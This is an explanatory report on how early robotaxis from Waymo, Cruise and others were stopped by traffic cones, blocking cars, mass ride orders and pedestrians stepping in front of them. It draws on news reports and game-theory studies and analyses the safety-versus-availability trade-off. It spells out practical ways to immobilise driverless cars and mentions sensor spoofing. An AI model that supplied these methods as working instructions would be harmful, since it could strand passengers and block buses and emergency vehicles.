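# How easily early robotaxis were manipulated, and what that shows about their robustness

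## How a robotaxi decides what to do, and what counts as manipulating it

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver in the car. Passengers order one through a phone app and enter an address, and an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all the driving, takes them there. Some of the newest models, such as Tesla's Cybercab, have no steering wheel or pedals. Robotaxis drive on ordinary streets, and since 2023 some people have found that they can stop one with a traffic cone, which they call coning, or by standing in front of it. How much these tricks reveal about the technology depends on what the car was doing when they worked, so it helps to know how a robotaxi gets from a camera image to pressing the brake.

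Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). It gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, according to state data discussed in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Tesla had 1,302 vehicles on Texas's register of automated vehicles on November 11, five more than Waymo had there, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), though a registered car is not necessarily in service. Among Chinese companies, Pony.ai reported 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September in its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026) reports that WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in July and that Baidu's Apollo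 Go covered 30 cities by October.

### From the sensors to the brakes

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard from which California's regulators take much of their vocabulary, includes a useful example. A driverless car detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, so it stops, but the object turns out to be an empty bag.

Waymo has described its software in enough detail to follow a car through those few seconds. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe broadly similar approaches, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The car first senses its surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each of the car's three kinds of sensor contributes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, captures three-dimensional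 shape. Cameras add color and lettering, which let the system read a sign or a traffic light. Radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. For the bag, the sensors might detect a bulky, pale, motionless object, but none of them can measure its weight, which is what matters here.

Perception software then turns the readings into a list of things on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component called the sensor fusion encoder, which merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects with their meanings. It has to be quick, because something may appear from behind a parked car. Alongside it runs a slower vision-language model, which processes images and text together and which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. It handles unusual scenes where the geometry is misleading. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane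 beside it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

Both components feed a stage that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, or paths through space and time, for the car. The car might steer around the bag, but only if the cyclist coming up in the next lane is likely to leave a gap. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that risks a collision. It can block a swerve into the cyclist's path, but there is presumably much less reason for it to block a gentle stop. Finally, the control system converts the chosen trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking. This loop repeats many times a second, so a car stopped in front of the bag keeps making the same decision for as long as the bag looks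 solid.

### The supports around the car

Waymo treats its detailed maps as one more input, a sort of memory, which leaves the onboard computer free to deal with whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The maps don't show the bag or a cone that somebody put down a minute ago, so the computer has to deal with those too.

The operator also restricts where and when the system drives. The system's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, weather and times for which the developer built it. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, by day, at no more than 25 mph. A company can use such limits to keep its cars out of snow, but a city taxi service has to drive among pedestrians, including some who may play pranks on the cars.

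SAE's definition of the driving task excludes the choice of destination. A separate function, dispatch, uses customers' orders to decide which car goes to which address. A crowd can therefore misuse dispatch even when every car drives correctly. Hong's *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026) recounts how Riley Walz got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time. The cars piled up, and the company disabled rides until the next morning. Emergency officials can also restrict where the cars go. Under *Order to Adopt*, a set of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, they can designate an avoidance area, and the company must then direct its cars to leave it or stay out.

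When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a question to remote assistance, staff elsewhere who normally answer without steering the vehicle. In the bag example, an assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognizes an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that reaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones and sends a request for someone to confirm which lane the cones close. The assistant may also tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The driving system can reject the advice, and it keeps driving or stays stopped while it waits for an answer.

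In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox all wrote that their remote assistants advise the vehicles and do not drive them. According to Tesla's letter, however, its staff may take direct control as a last resort, once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

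Few people do this work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of what was then 3,000 cars, or one assistant for every 43 cars. That can work when questions arrive one at a time, since an answer takes seconds and, by Waymo's account, the car resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. Outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity there is. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies his staff questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help.

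If advice is not enough to get a stranded car moving, Waymo's roadside staff retrieve it by hand. This is probably the slowest kind of support, because the crew may have to get through the traffic the car is holding up.

### Why the car stops, and what a stop costs

SAE defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A robotaxi must be able to reach this state without human help, for instance after a computer fault or when conditions fall outside its operational design domain. A brief stop in front of a bag is ordinary driving, and the trip may resume in a moment, but much the same reasoning favors stopping in both situations.

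Let *p* be the probability that the bag hides something the car must not hit, *H* the harm of hitting it, and *D* the harm of stopping. Driving on has an expected harm of *p* × *H*, while stopping does harm *D* whatever the bag contains, so the car should stop whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. If a serious collision is a million times worse than a short delay, the car should stop whenever *p* is above one in a million. Real planners are more complex, but the same imbalance between the two harms explains why a robotaxi will often stop for something that a human driver would roll past. It also means that anyone who wants to stop a robotaxi only has to raise its estimate of *p* slightly.

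The result changes when *D* is large, as it can be in a live traffic lane. Other drivers can run into a car stopped there. The car can also hold up a bus or an ambulance, which SAE's definition leaves out because it refers only to the risk of a crash. SAE still accepts a stop within the current travel path as a possible minimal risk condition. Sometimes nothing better is available. In Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *Minimal risk condition*, a highway car with a minor sensor fault can pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with damaged forward lidar may have to stop at once.

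Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argued in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a standard for how good the stop must be. If the term covers whatever stop a system can manage, every system that can stop achieves one, and the term no longer separates a capable design from a poor one. Smith would distinguish the condition a system can reach from the one it should be expected to reach. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car stays where it is, and no driver could do better. If a car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best it can do. But the driving system has failed in this case, because the wheels and the road are fine and a working system would have reached the shoulder.

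Smith concedes that it is tricky to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could count as either. But the distinction seems right for robotaxis that stop because they cannot resolve a situation. Nothing is wrong with the rest of the vehicle, and a human driver would often have moved on or pulled over.

*D* also grows with the number of cars that stop. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. *D* grows with urgency too. Citing a shooting in Austin, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) points out that remote supervision is limited when a vehicle, or the public around it, needs someone to intervene at once.

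### Four things that news reports mix

Denver police believe that one man has egged Waymo cars at least 30 times since September 2026. He has also obstructed them with his Toyota and with traffic cones, according to a police report described in Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Blocking a car and throwing eggs at it are different acts for anyone judging how robust the cars are, even if a news story can call both vandalism.

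Manipulation means deliberately causing a vehicle or fleet to behave in a way its operator does not want, through inputs it normally accepts. The Toyota, the cones and Walz's fifty orders all fit that description. Physical damage affects the car as an object and barely involves its software. Adversarial examples and spoofing both rely on deception. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. Spoofing feeds a sensor false signals, so that it reports things that are not there or misses things that are. An edge case is an unusual situation that the system handles badly without anyone intending harm.

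| Kind of event | Example | What the person needs | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation through accepted inputs | Fifty people order cars to one dead-end street (Hong) | A phone and an account each, and some organizing; no technical skill or access to the car's software | Availability; safety too, if the stopped cars block other people |
| Physical damage | Someone smashes a car or sets it on fire (Stumpf) | A tool or a flame, and physical reach of the car | Availability, and the safety of anyone inside or nearby |
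| Adversarial examples and spoofing | Stickers on a stop sign lead an image classifier to read a different sign; a laser makes a lidar report an object that is not there | Knowledge of the model or sensor, often special equipment, and a position from which to use it | Safety, if the car acts on the false picture; availability, if it merely stops |
| Edge case with no attacker | A Waymo passes a school bus with its stop sign out, after wrong advice from a remote assistant (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) | Nothing, since nobody is trying | Safety in this case; in others, availability |

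Most incidents can be classified by whether somebody intended them and whether the system perceived the street correctly. When a prankster puts a cone in front of a robotaxi, a system that detects the cone has made no error of perception. Spoofing the lidar, by contrast, gives the system a false picture of the street. If a road crew leaves the same cone in an odd place and the car gets stuck, the incident is an edge case rather than manipulation, because nobody intended it.

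Some events fit more than one category. Egg on a camera is dirt, but it might also degrade the camera's images. Walz's orders for fifty rides from a dead end were valid, although nobody meant to take the rides. The table's third column is a more useful guide to risk than these categories because it shows how many people could do each thing on a given evening.

### Safety, availability and robustness

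Safety here means the absence of unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, as in the California DMV's definition of a safety case (a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe). Availability is the share of time in which a vehicle or service can do its job. A robotaxi with a flat battery in a locked depot is extremely safe but has zero availability. One that drove over every bag without slowing would rarely keep a passenger waiting, but it would be unsafe because a bag might have something in it.

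The Denver eggs show that an act can cost a robotaxi company money and take cars off the road even when nobody is hurt and prosecutors see no crime. A spokesperson for the district attorney said that there was no damage and therefore, in the office's view, no crime. Waymo still had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them.

Robustness means keeping acceptable behavior when inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen by an opponent, so it depends on which behavior is being judged. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports, from Waymo's own data, 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million miles, yet fifty people with phones could interrupt the company's service for a night. A car that stops gently whenever someone shows it a cone may be robustly safe but easy to put out of service. This distinction between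 safety and availability works well enough on a quiet side street but fails on a fast road, where stopping is itself a hazard.

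## Stopping a car with a traffic cone

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video explaining how to stop a driverless taxi. The instructions were to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and gently place the cone on its hood (Taylor, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, 2023). Three years later Denver's egg thrower could still stop Waymo's cars with cones, which he put on the road instead of the hood.

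### The Week of Cone

Safe Street Rebel campaigned for cycling, walking and public transit, and against what it called car dominance. Before it turned to robotaxis, its members blocked vehicles parked in bike lanes and put up signs at hard-to-spot bus stops. Quite a few of them worked in tech, and they compared coning to the original idea of hacking, according to Mission Local (2023).

The group timed its campaign, the Week of Cone, to an upcoming California Public Utilities Commission vote on whether Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since left the business, could charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. The activists objected that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, filmed everyone around them and kept the streets designed for cars, and that nobody had asked the residents. One member told ABC7 News for *San Francisco group placing traffic cones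 on self-driving cars to disable them* that, when riding a bus, they wondered whether a robotaxi would stall in front of it and strand all 40 passengers. The city's fire chief had similar complaints. Taylor reports that the fire department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, including some in which the cars ran over hoses or blocked fire engines.

On the fourth night of the campaign, a reporter from Mission Local went out with four members on bicycles. Within 45 minutes they had stopped a Waymo and a Cruise on Steiner Street, and they stopped a second Cruise later that evening. Their rules were to leave alone cars with passengers and cars at bus stops or in the middle of an intersection, and not to take cones from real hazards. They didn't always keep to these rules. Dark windows hid one passenger, who swore at them from inside a Waymo, and afterward they agreed to call out "clear" once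 they were sure a car was empty. The two cars on Steiner Street stopped in the middle of the road, which is hard to reconcile with the group's wish to be provocative without being disruptive.

SFist's *Pranksters claim they can stop self driving cars with orange cones* (2023) initially doubted the claim because the video consisted of clips only two or three seconds long, but reporting from the street soon confirmed it. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), an NPR story, describes a car with a cone on its hood flashing its orange side lights and then sitting still. On their best night, the activists stopped about ten vehicles, including at least one Cruise they had stopped before.

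Waymo replied that the group's understanding of how the cars work was "incorrect" and that coning was vandalism, according to *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* (Stumpf, 2023). Cruise told Taylor that the pranks had little effect on its fleet but could cause congestion for residents. The city's transportation agency, which shared many of the activists' complaints, refused to endorse anything that left more stalled cars on the streets. In August the commission approved the expansion by three votes to one.

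### Eggs in Denver

Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026 and runs more than 100 cars there. According to the police report, a man stops his Corolla in front of a Waymo, then takes cones from his trunk and sets them around the Waymo so that it cannot move. Sometimes he throws eggs from his own seat. The Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, so several reporters have guessed at a motive, but the police have not publicly identified him and his reasons are unknown.

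A Waymo investigator told a detective that the company had recorded about 30 incidents involving the same suspect, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, and Waymo sought charges over seven of them. Unlike the San Francisco group, which tried to check for passengers, the man does not seem to do so. Jeff Hunley was riding a Waymo to the Union Station neighborhood when the eggs hit it, and he filmed the incident on his phone. In an account relayed by Attack of the Fanboy, he was "more shocked than scared" and doubted that the man had noticed him.

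Denver's prosecutors at first declined to bring charges because they saw no damage, and a deputy district attorney called the case a civil matter. After the story spread, a spokesperson said the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to make the man stop (Tangermann, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, 2026). According to Stumpf, officials were still investigating on December 3 whether they could charge him.

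Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, which summarizes a Daily Mail report, cites Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado. Dunn argues that the cleaning bills likely meet the threshold for criminal mischief, provided prosecutors can prove that the man knowingly caused damage. His argument depends on the eggs, because cones alone would leave no cleaning bill.

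In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism in a case that involved a cone but also considerable damage. According to the complaint described in CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*, he dove onto the hood of one Waymo and put a cone on its sensors. He also allegedly broke a mirror and caved in a windshield on other cars. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) separates the counts by whether the damage exceeded $400. Boing Boing's *Waymo sues accused robotaxi vandals* (2024) describes two civil suits by Waymo for hundreds of thousands of dollars, neither involving a cone. One was over a rammed car and the other over slashed tires on at least 19 vehicles.

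It is therefore still unclear whether gently placing a cone on an empty car is illegal, as it was when NPR covered the protests in 2023. A reader commenting on Mission Local's story suggested California's offenses of tampering with a vehicle and interfering with its driver or mechanism, which might fit better than vandalism. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026) describes plans for ticketing the cars and helping disabled riders, which would not obviously help to prosecute people who obstruct the cars.

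### Why a cone works

Reporters have explained the effect in three different ways, and Tangermann gives two of them in a single article.

One explanation is that the cone blocks the car's sensors. Hackaday's *Coning cars for fun and non profit* (2023) and The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* both say that a cone on the hood obstructs the cameras and lidar, and a car that cannot see the road should stop. If this is right, any object that blocks as much of the view will work equally well. But a cone is narrow and would hide only a narrow part of the road from sensors on the roof.

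The cone might instead count as an obstacle touching the car. The planning software would then detect a solid object against the front of the car, blocking every path forward. Since the cone moves with the car, it would never get farther away. According to a post on the blog Loving My Cars (2023), any fairly large object placed on the hood stops the cars, and activists chose cones because they are easy to find and unlikely to scratch anything.

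The remaining explanation is that the cars stop because of what a cone signifies. Mission Local reported that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, says that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that it cannot pass. In that case, the cone's orange color and shape would matter a great deal, and a brown box would not have the same effect.

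A few experiments on a closed track could tell these apart:

| If the car stops because... | Tall box on the hood | Flat box on the hood, hiding little of the road | Cones on the road, with room to drive around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cone blocks a sensor | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| an object is touching the car | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| a cone means a closed road | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |

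Nobody seems to have published such a test. Neither company answered NPR's questions about why cones work, and SFist noted that both had carefully avoided confirming or denying that they do. Waymo never said which part of the activists' understanding was incorrect. It almost certainly didn't mean that the cars keep driving, because reporters watched them stop. It may have objected to the idea that the cone disables the car, since a car waiting for an obstacle to be removed is working normally.

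The best outside evidence comes from Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, who found that ordinary objects could make open-source driving software drive dangerously. Wan told NPR that this happens partly because developers deliberately make the software cautious, which sometimes keeps a car from driving normally when the road is safe. Wan did not study Cruise's or Waymo's own code, so the evidence makes it plausible that their cars stop because their software is cautious, but it does not show what triggers the stop.

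The best guess is that a cone on the hood stops the car because the car detects an obstacle touching it. The alternatives, that a narrow cone blocks the car's sensors or that the car mistakes its own hood for a construction site, seem less plausible. Waymo's cars do treat cones on the road as a sign that a lane may be closed, since they sometimes send remote staff questions about which lane a row of cones closes. But the Denver man may not be relying on this. His Corolla has already stopped the car, so the cones only have to keep it from pulling out around him, and a ring of trash cans might do that just as well.

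The explanations can also all be true at once, and the right fix depends on how much each contributes. Extra sensors would help a car that cannot see past the cone, but not one that detects the cone clearly and will not push it.

### Getting the car moving again

A human driver could remove a cone from the hood and drive off in less than a minute, but a robotaxi cannot pick anything up. A remote assistant may recognize the prank but cannot remove the cone. Carlist's *Grassroots Movement Rebels Against Robotaxis In San Francisco* (2023) reports that the car would not drive again until someone removed the cone or restarted its systems. In practice, a company crew did this, and the activists said one could arrive in as little as 10 minutes. A passerby could remove the cone sooner if they knew that was all the car needed.

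A human driver faced with cones on the road can back up, nudge a cone aside with the bumper, or honk. A robotaxi has fewer choices, and an assistant's advice helps it only if there is a gap that the driving system will accept.

Waymo's early years in Arizona allow a rough comparison, because its cars there still had backup drivers. Jalopnik's *The Good People Of Phoenix Are Egging The Self-Driving Google Cars* draws on police reports from 2020 onward, in which a man in a black car egged several Waymos, so having a person at the wheel did not prevent the egging. But when an angry motorcyclist came up to another car, its backup driver got away, which the cones in Denver make impossible. A passenger is a poor substitute for a crew, because anyone would find it unpleasant to get out and move the cones while somebody throws things.

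### What each side pays

The man spends little on his attacks. He can use the same cones every night, and the San Francisco activists got theirs for free by picking up abandoned ones. A commenter under Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) put the price of a dozen jumbo eggs at about $2.50. At a dozen per attack, 30 attacks would take $75 worth of eggs, plus gas and his time.

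Reports conflict on Waymo's costs. Tangermann, Jalopnik and Attack of the Fanboy put the cleaning at roughly $2,000 in total, while Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. The lower account works out at about $67 per incident if it covers all 30 incidents, or $286 if it covers only the seven that Waymo reported to the police. The higher account implies a total of $24,000 to $60,000. Waymo has therefore spent between $27 and $800 for every dollar of eggs. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, but even at the low end Waymo spent far more than the eggs cost.

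Waymo also loses fares while a car is off the road for cleaning. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site summarizing an investigation by Fast Company, reports that Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week with just over 4,000 cars, or about 18 rides per car per day. At an assumed average fare of $20, each day off the road costs about $360. A new service like Denver's is probably less busy.

Based on the same figures, a cone alone probably costs the company very little. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, told Fast Company that a robotaxi stoppage takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve. At 18 rides a day, the car loses a quarter of a ride in that time, so the main expense is the crew's time. Other people may lose far more. If the stopped car holds up a bus with 40 passengers for 20 minutes, they lose more than 13 hours in total, and neither the prankster nor Waymo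 compensates them.

### Why it still worked in 2026

Engineers may not have managed to solve the problem. Recognizing a cone on the hood should not be hard by now, since no road crew would put one there and Waymo has a vision-language model for unusual scenes. The difficulty is choosing a response, because jerking forward to shake the cone off would throw it into a street where somebody was standing a moment ago. Cones on the road are harder to interpret, because a prankster's look exactly like a road crew's, and software that learned to ignore them might ignore real ones too. A Waymo tried to drive through a construction zone in Denver in the same September that the eggings began, according to KUNC.

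The operators still have a good case for making the cars stop. The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* criticizes the cars for using maximum caution whenever they are unsure how to proceed, which makes them very easy to defeat. But a commenter on Schneier on Security's *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023) raised the alternative of a driverless car that keeps going while dragging large debris. Three months after the Week of Cone, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A car that refuses to move while something is touching it would not have dragged her. In Denver, too, a man on foot is within arm's reach of the car, so even a driving system that knew the cones were fake would have a reason to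 stay where it was.

The attacks are also rare. NPR reported that Waymo had about 100 cars on San Francisco's streets at any given time in 2023 and Cruise ran 300 at night, so the activists affected roughly one car in 40 on their most successful night. If 100 cars in Denver each give nine rides a day, half the national average, they give 27,000 rides a month. Even if all 30 incidents happened in one month, that would be about one for every 900 rides. An engineering team would probably give this a much lower priority than construction zones.

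Stopping is most likely a deliberate choice, and Waymo has probably had little reason to revisit it while so few people exploit it. Calling the police is cheaper than changing how the car treats obstacles, and it doesn't risk making the car less cautious around real ones. This remains an inference without the companies' own account. Stopping would become more expensive if a few hundred people put cones on cars on the same evening, because each stopped car might need someone to come and free it.

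## Exploiting a car that always gives way

Standing in front of a robotaxi stops it as surely as coning does and takes no equipment. People have done it as a prank and out of anger. Years earlier, researchers worried that pedestrians who knew a car would always stop might walk out in front of it just to cross sooner, and that the habit could spread through a whole city.

### The freezing robot problem

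Robotics researchers call it the freezing robot problem when a robot is too cautious to get anywhere. In the original definition, which *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes, the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stays where it is or makes needless maneuvers. This can happen without anyone intending it, because in a dense crowd the places where each person might be a few seconds from now can cover all the floor ahead. Performance also drops before the robot freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites one study in which performance was three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square meter, and another in which robots did not freeze until 0.55.

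Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, use the same name for a strategic problem. Once pedestrians understand that a car always yields, they may push in front of it at every encounter, so it makes no progress on a busy street. Better prediction can help a robot in an ordinary crowd, because people usually make room for one another and a planner that expects this will find gaps. It helps a car much less when the people around it have learned that they don't need to make room.

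### Crossing with impunity

Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, worked out the consequences for cities in an article published online in 2016 and in print in 2018. His summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians play a version of it at every crosswalk without a signal. They mostly let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because they would be hurt much worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. Careful drivers therefore get through town faster because pedestrians worry about careless ones.

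A self-driving car that never drinks and always follows the law loses this advantage. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could cross in front of it with impunity, and that in dense city centers such cars would be slow enough to push people toward walking and cycling. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for the passenger, it would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children." He told the university's magazine, in *Driving change*, that he wanted to step in front of one but always saw them "a bit too late."

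His argument has two conditions, one of which is that the car must have room to brake. Camara and Fox divide the approach into zones by who can still prevent a collision. Far from the car, the pedestrian can get clear unaided; closer in, only the car can prevent a collision; and closest, nobody can. At 25 mph, a car braking hard, at 7 meters per second squared, still needs about 9 meters to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes take effect. It will hit anyone who steps out closer than that, even if it is programmed to always give way.

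The other condition is that most cars on the road drive themselves. Waymo's fleet is far too small for that, so a pedestrian who walks out in front of a robotaxi may still encounter a human driver in the next lane.

### How large a threat would be enough

Suppose a pedestrian saves 5 seconds by going first and regards a collision as equivalent to losing 100 seconds. Waiting for the car counts as zero. If the car refuses to yield with probability *q*, stepping out gains 5 seconds with probability 1 − *q* and loses 100 with probability *q*, so its average value in seconds is

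5 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* = 5 − 105*q*.

This is positive whenever *q* is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. A car that always yields has a *q* of zero, so stepping out is always better than waiting. If the car did not yield in 5% of cases and everyone knew it, waiting would be better.

A hundred seconds is an unrealistically low value to place on avoiding being run over. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) suggests that people would value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds. At one million, the threshold falls to 5/1,000,005, or about one in 200,000. If the collision shortens the pedestrian's life by 40 years, the threshold is about one in 250 million.

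A tiny threat would therefore be enough to deter a pedestrian who calculates the risk. The threat doesn't have to be deliberate, since a one in 200,000 chance that the car fails to detect the pedestrian deters just as well. Stepping out to save 5 seconds makes sense only for someone extremely confident in the car's sensors and brakes. Real pedestrians can't tell a one in 200,000 chance from zero, and they probably judge the risk by whether they have seen these cars stop for other people.

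No company could openly make even the tiny threat, because it works only if the company announces that its cars occasionally drive at people on purpose. Camara and Fox point out that if a car kills someone because of a deliberate programming decision, a court might treat the decision as premeditation, which makes the death murder rather than manslaughter. According to the Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, Volvo and Google instead said they would voluntarily accept liability for collisions, which pushes them to avoid all contact with pedestrians.

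The threat not to give way would also hurt the wrong people. If every pedestrian believed it and acted on it, the cars would never have to carry it out, but children, drunks and people who hadn't heard of it would still step out. If one in ten of Waymo's half a million weekly rides met such a person, and the cars refused to give way in one of every 200,000 such encounters, there would be a deliberate collision roughly every four weeks.

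### Making a bully late

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a threat that hurts nobody. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small tasks, to play an online game. The player's car and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each of the 20 rounds paid 13 cents, minus a cent for every two seconds the player took to cross. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way, and this was the player's car in half the rounds.

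The 18 players in the control group faced a cautious self-driving car, which drove onto the bridge when it had the right of way but backed off if the player came at it. The other 37 players faced a car that behaved the same way until they bullied it. In the next round, it took the bridge first and blocked it for 18 seconds, honking throughout, which cost the player about 9 cents. If the player then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

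The researchers derived the 18 seconds from a calculation they call a Stackelberg punishment. Assuming that the player responds as well as possible, the car uses the policy that earns it the most while holding the player's earnings to a chosen cap, here 2 cents. Blocking the bridge forever would punish the player more, but the car would never get across either.

About 15% of each group never bullied the car. All 16 control players who bullied it once did so again, while 14 of the 31 who did so in the group that faced punishment stopped after one attempt. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The control players mostly knew they were taking advantage of the car. One called it "completely submissive," and only 32% rated their own driving as fair, compared with 73% of the other group.

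The punishment often failed, since 17 of the 31 bullied the car again. The car also honked, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the delay, although players mostly mentioned the delay in their comments. Nobody could get hurt, and only a few cents were at stake. The result is hard to apply to a street mainly because each player met the same car 20 times in a row. A robotaxi may never meet the same pedestrian again, so its operator would need to recognize people across the fleet and record who had misbehaved. Camara and Fox warn that models of individual pedestrians would face consent requirements under European data protection law.

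### Chicken at walking pace, or slower

Soni and Fox had 27 volunteers each walk 20 times across the path of a real vehicle, a one-seat pod with a depth camera. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 meters per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. To match that speed, the volunteers had to take small steps and put a foot on every floor tile. A person in the vehicle held down a switch that cut power to the motors when released.

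The vehicle chose its speed with a model called Sequential Chicken, which turns the single decision above into a series. The model divides both paths into boxes. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle each move one box (slow) or two (fast), without knowing what the other will choose. Both do better by getting past the crossing point quickly, and both are penalized if they are in it together. The model works backward from the end, using the value of each later position to find the best choice in the one before. The best strategy is to choose at random, with a chance of slowing down that rises toward one half as the two get closer, so some threat of a collision always remains.

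Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested, meaning that the pedestrian and the vehicle would have reached the crossing point at about the same time. Pedestrians eventually won 57% of these. This is very weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each pedestrian win and farther back after each loss. These adjustments produced many close contests, but they also pushed the result toward an even split.

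The timing of pedestrians' decisions to give way is more informative. Hardly any had given way 4 meters from the crossing point, but nearly all had by the time they reached it, much as the model predicts. However, the model fit best when the researchers assumed that pedestrians counted a collision as a loss of only 3 seconds, although the vehicle was programmed to count it as a loss of 100. In the one-shot game, such a pedestrian would step out unless the car refused to yield more than 62% of the time.

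People would obviously give up more than 3 seconds to avoid being injured. But a nudge at 0.2 meters per second would hardly hurt, and the volunteers knew that a person on board would stop the vehicle. The model also counts an uncomfortably close pass as a collision, so the 3 seconds may be how much time people would give up to avoid a near miss. Camara and Fox report that an earlier laboratory study, in which pairs of people walked toward each other, also gave about 3 seconds. In their virtual reality experiments, where a simulated car could hit the participant, people would give up almost any amount of time to avoid a collision. People seem to play chicken when the danger feels unreal, as it does with a very safe robotaxi.

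Three volunteers went further and forced emergency stops. All three later said they had been deliberately testing the person with the switch and would have been less aggressive without that protection. They were only three people, but they did roughly what a prankster does to a robotaxi, and for a similar reason.

### Trapped inside

The best-documented cases on real streets have little to do with saving time. In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding home through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man crossed in front of it, doubled back and started screaming. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while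 someone stood nearby and that they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began to cheer the man on, distracting him, and he wandered far enough away for the car to drive off.

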